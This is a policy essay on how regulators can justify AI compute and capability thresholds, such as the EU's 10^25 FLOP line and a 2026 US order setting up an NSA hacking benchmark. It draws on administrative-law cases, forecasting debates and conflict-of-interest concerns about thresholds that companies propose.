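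European judges ask more of legislators. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice annulled part of a reform of cotton subsidies because the Council couldn't show that it had considered all the relevant facts. The estimate of whether cotton would remain profitable had left out some of the farmers' labour costs. The deadline for challenging the AI Act directly in court passed in 2024, but a developer that contests a later decision about its own model can argue that the threshold used in that decision was unlawful. The EU's institutions should therefore be able to produce the data that supports the 10^25 threshold.

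### What an agency may admit

It would be risky as well as dishonest for an agency that doubts scaling theory to keep quiet about its doubts in court. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason, to help enforce voting rights, was contrived. An agency that privately regarded the scaling laws as irrelevant but publicly relied on them would also be giving a contrived reason.

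Two members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Bradford and Gilinsky, wrote that they were dissatisfied with the zero-release assumption, but stressed that its purpose was limited and that the estimates as a whole were cautious. Their candour did not hurt the Commission in the Supreme Court, which treated their statements as support for the rule. But the Commission as a whole thought the assumption was more likely true than false, so the case doesn't permit an agency to rely on something it considers false.

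An agency may use a default assumption while the evidence is unsettled, but it can't keep using one after accepting evidence that it is wrong. The D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's chloroform standard for that reason in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), which concerned what it means for a standard to use the best available science.

An agency can be open about its doubts if it defends only the claim it relies on, which is that models above its threshold are dangerous more often than models below it. The table shows how several positions would probably fare in an American court, assuming that the statute allows the agency to base its threshold on compute.

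| What the agency tells the court | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It hasn't decided why compute goes with capability, but recent tests show that it does | The threshold should survive if the agency answered criticism of the tests |
| It thinks the usual explanation is wrong, but the pattern holds anyway | Good enough for choosing models to examine; weak support for a number meant to last five years |
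| It doesn't know whether the pattern holds and wants reports so that it can find out | Probably good enough for a light reporting duty |
| It accepts that a company's model is harmless but allows no exceptions | Vulnerable for the same reason as the MDI listing |
| It thinks compute has nothing to do with danger | The threshold should fail unless it serves some other purpose |

The agency's record (the documents it relied on when it made the rule) must contain the evidence for whichever position it takes. For the first position, that means the test results, how the agency chose which models to test, the main rival explanations, and whether the threshold would change under any of them. The record should also contain the agency's replies to critics and the date by which it will test the pattern again. McGarity and Wagner found that courts tolerate a great deal of imperfection if the agency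 explains it in advance, but much less if its lawyers explain it afterwards.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

A court ruling can't answer the objection that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The state owes an explanation to the people it restricts, especially when the policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. If a state restricted the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and researchers who lost access could fairly ask why they should give the models up to prevent a speculative disaster.

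Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. One way is to count how often similar things have happened, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar enough has happened. Another is to derive the probability from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer can with an asteroid's orbit, but there is no such theory of AI. The forecaster is left with personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

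A good general record doesn't settle which group to believe, because it comes mostly from fairly common events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.1 percent. If the first is right, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of them happens, compared with 90 percent if the second is right. A long period without disasters is therefore only weak evidence that the second forecaster is better.

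But doing nothing also rests on a forecast. A government that doesn't regulate open models is assuming that they won't cause a disaster, or that it will be able to act in time if they start to, and it can't prove this either. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point about leaded petrol in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* when it said that watchdog agencies have no "crystal balls" but must still assess unprecedented dangers, sometimes with little or no evidence. The government owes an explanation to the people an attack might kill as much as to the researchers who want the models.

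I think this reply correctly shows that a government needs reasons for inaction too, but it doesn't show, as its supporters want, that a number nobody can justify becomes a good reason to restrict someone. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people who think the state needs a stronger case for restricting freedom than for leaving it alone will still side with Narayanan and Kapoor. Those who think a government is equally responsible for harms it causes and harms it fails to prevent will not, and better forecasting won't resolve that disagreement.

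A government can often justify a threshold without settling how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments respond to the risk with policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Governments can use the cost rule to test for such policies, because people who disagree about the risk may still all put it above the cut-off for a particular duty.

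Suppose informed people put the chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous at anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent. If failing to catch a dangerous model is at least as bad as requiring 200 needless reports, the probability needed to justify requiring a short report is just under 0.5 percent, so even the least worried of these people should accept the requirement. If failing to catch one is only as bad as 20 needless bans, the probability needed to justify a ban is 4.8 percent, and some of them can reasonably reject it. The government would then need better evidence or a lighter measure.

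Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has limited force against compute thresholds, because most thresholds now in effect trigger reports and evaluations, which a government can defend without estimating the probability of extinction. The argument is a serious problem for a cap on training, whose supporters rely heavily on such estimates.

### Models as answer machines

A government might have good reasons for a threshold and still present them badly. A model is a set of assumptions and judgements that helps people think about a problem. *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual, 2010) warns that officials and judges instead treat models as "answer machines", which take in data and produce a fact that settles the policy. People who expect a model to give the answer tend to trust it completely until somebody shows them its uncertainty, and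 then may reject it completely.

Judges have sometimes scrutinized agencies' models too little and sometimes demanded too much precision from them. Usually they defer to the agency without looking closely. One survey of lawsuits over the US Forest Service's planning models found only one reported case in which a court struck down a model, despite credible criticism in several others. But in 1983 a federal appeals court overturned a ban on a formaldehyde-based insulation foam, partly because the government had relied on one large study of rats to estimate the cancer risk to people. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," the judges wrote. Under that standard, regulators could ban hardly any carcinogens until enough people had developed cancer to provide precise data.

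Both sides in a dispute can exploit the misunderstanding. An official who made an unpopular choice can say that the model required it, and can hide the choice among technical assumptions that few outsiders will read. In California's San Joaquin Valley, a plan for reducing air pollution described the uncertainty in modelling only in general terms, without enough detail for readers to see what risks it posed to health or the economy. An opponent of regulation can demand certainty that no model provides, and attack one small assumption after another until the agency gives up.

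A compute threshold is a decision about whom to examine, but it is unusually easy to mistake for a measurement of danger because it looks like a physical constant. An official can make this mistake by telling a developer that its model has systemic risk because it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as though somebody had discovered that the risk begins at 10^25. A critic can make it too, by pointing to one weak model above the line and calling the whole law unscientific. The roundness of the number is a small point in its favour, because a threshold of 1.37 × 10^25 would suggest false precision. *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes a checklist for models used in policy and gives an example of such precision, in which a museum guard says that a fossil is 60 million and 9 years old because it was 60 million years old when he started work nine years ago.

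Wagner and colleagues want judges to check how an agency built and used a model instead of asking whether the model's output is true. Judges would ask whether the agency disclosed its assumptions, tried more than one model, and let a varied group of people criticise the result. This would suit AI forecasts, since a judge can tell whether an agency tried a second forecast much more easily than whether the first one was right. But agencies may learn to produce long documents that satisfy the checklist and change nothing, as many have done with environmental impact statements. A court should therefore also ask what the agency would have done differently if the second forecast had been right.

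### What a regulator should have to do

A regulator that wants its threshold to survive in court, and to be fair to people who reject the theory behind it, should meet six requirements:

1. State what the threshold is for, which claim it relies on, and who disputes that claim.
2. Report the evidence separately from the judgement about which mistakes would be worse.
3. Publish the data and code, or let an independent reviewer check whatever has to stay secret.
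4. Name the people who built and paid for the model, and say what they stand to gain from its results.
5. Hear the people at risk as well as the companies, before settling on a number.
6. Let a developer contest its own classification, and let anyone with new evidence ask for a revision.

Disclosing the dispute gives an agency's opponents an argument to use against it, but they will usually find the dispute anyway, and a doubt does more damage when a critic uncovers it than when the agency has already explained why it doesn't affect the decision. A harder problem is that AI has had no recognised body to say what experts agree on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving that job to the field's largest conference. The model is the UN's climate panel, which seeks agreement through discussion instead of voting, uses standard terms for levels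 of probability, and records dissent. Many people who attend NeurIPS work for AI companies, which also help to fund it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, but NeurIPS would still be awkwardly placed to settle a dispute about which of those companies to regulate.

Nobody can separate evidence from values completely, as the dispute over borderline oestrogen tests showed, but an agency can publish its results under each definition of "dangerous". If a model that completes half the steps of an attack is dangerous under one definition and harmless under another, the agency should show readers how each definition would change the threshold. *Pfizer* also supports this requirement, because the judges distinguished the scientific assessment of a risk from the political decision about how much risk is acceptable.

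Publishing the data and code behind a threshold lets outsiders find mistakes. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that public debt above 90 percent of a country's annual output was unsafe. Governments used that threshold in arguments about austerity until researchers at the University of Massachusetts reanalysed the data and found a coding error, too late to undo much of the damage. A regulator shouldn't publish developers' legitimate secrets, such as how they divide their compute, but it can publish the totals in broad bands and give the exact figures to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

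Regulators will find it hard to hear from everyone, because companies have the most to say and the most staff to say it. Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that businesses submit most of the comments on proposed American rules and that agencies adjust the rules to suit those businesses. AI companies also own most of the data. A hospital that a hacker might attack, or a student who relies on open models, is unlikely to file a statistical critique of a scaling law. A regulator could pay an independent group to examine the forecast on their behalf.

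These requirements would be excessive for a threshold that only triggers a one-page notification, and a regulator could meet them in that case with a few pages. The more burdensome a threshold is for those above it, and the longer it lasts, the more of this work the regulator should have to do before it takes effect.

### A benchmark that outsiders can't see

The American government's newest threshold meets few of these requirements. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking ability and deciding the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers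 and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners.

This threshold has one advantage for anyone who doubts the theory, which is that it measures a dangerous ability directly, so the government doesn't need to believe anything about compute. There is also good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train on them and some questions might reveal weaknesses in real systems.

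That reason justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the rest of the process. The NSA could disclose which kinds of attack count, how many tasks there are, what score makes a model "covered", and how often a repeat test gives a different result. Suppose there are 50 tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 25. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would reach that score by luck in more than a quarter of test runs. A developer that is told only the verdict can't know that it should ask for a second test.

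The NSA also has its own interest in seeing these models early. It breaks into foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it whether or not the model is dangerous. This doesn't mean its director will set the threshold too low, but someone outside the agency should be able to check. They should also be able to check the choice of trusted partners, since a company with early access gets a head start on its competitors.

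Companies had some influence over the burden. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. The order requires officials to design the framework with AI developers but doesn't provide for public comment. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, and because participation is voluntary, a developer would struggle to show that being "covered" had the direct legal consequences needed to sue.

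This may be tolerable in a voluntary arrangement that gives defenders time to fix their software, because a developer that distrusts the benchmark can decline the test, but it would not be an acceptable basis for forbidding a release. The order states that it doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, but a voluntary test can become compulsory in practice if officials use other powers against companies that decline it. If that happens, a developer should get the reasons for its classification and a chance to respond to them.

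American courts have required something like this before, even in matters of national security. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), President Obama had ordered a company with Chinese owners to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply. For the classified part of an AI benchmark, the government could let reviewers with security clearances repeat a sample of the tests. It could also give an inspector general a sealed copy of the threshold before testing begins, so that someone could later confirm that the government hadn't changed it to catch or spare a particular company.

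### Thresholds proposed by the companies they would bind

A regulator should take companies' proposals seriously, because companies know more about their models than anyone else, but it should also ask what each proposal would do for the company making it. OpenAI suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and Anthropic replied with evidence that loss is a poor measure. Both may have been sincere, but a regulator can't judge a measure by a company's sincerity. It can instead ask both companies for the same data on all their models and check which measure better predicts the results of tests it runs itself.

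Anthropic's proposal for a threshold of 10^25 is more credible than most because the company expects it to cover more of its own models than its competitors', and people rightly give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. But a rule that burdens the company proposing it can still help that company if it burdens smaller rivals more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 1 percent for one that takes in $500 million. A regulator should therefore look at the effect on competitors as well as on the proposer.

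A threshold is harder to justify when the evidence behind it is secret. Anthropic may have had a good reason for cutting evidence from METR's public report, but a regulator shouldn't base a rule for the whole industry on a figure that only one of the regulated companies can check. If Anthropic wanted a forecast of its own progress to determine the threshold, it should have to show the underlying data to the regulator and to a reviewer its competitors also trust.

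The regulator should also be able to justify a company's proposal without the company's data. If tests of other developers' models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP also find dangerous abilities, the regulator has a reason for the lower threshold that doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. If only Anthropic's models have these abilities, the likelier explanation is that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, and the regulator might do better to designate those models individually. In either case, the regulator should publish the proposal, the proposer's interests and the independent results together, and give the companies the proposal would newly cover time to reply.
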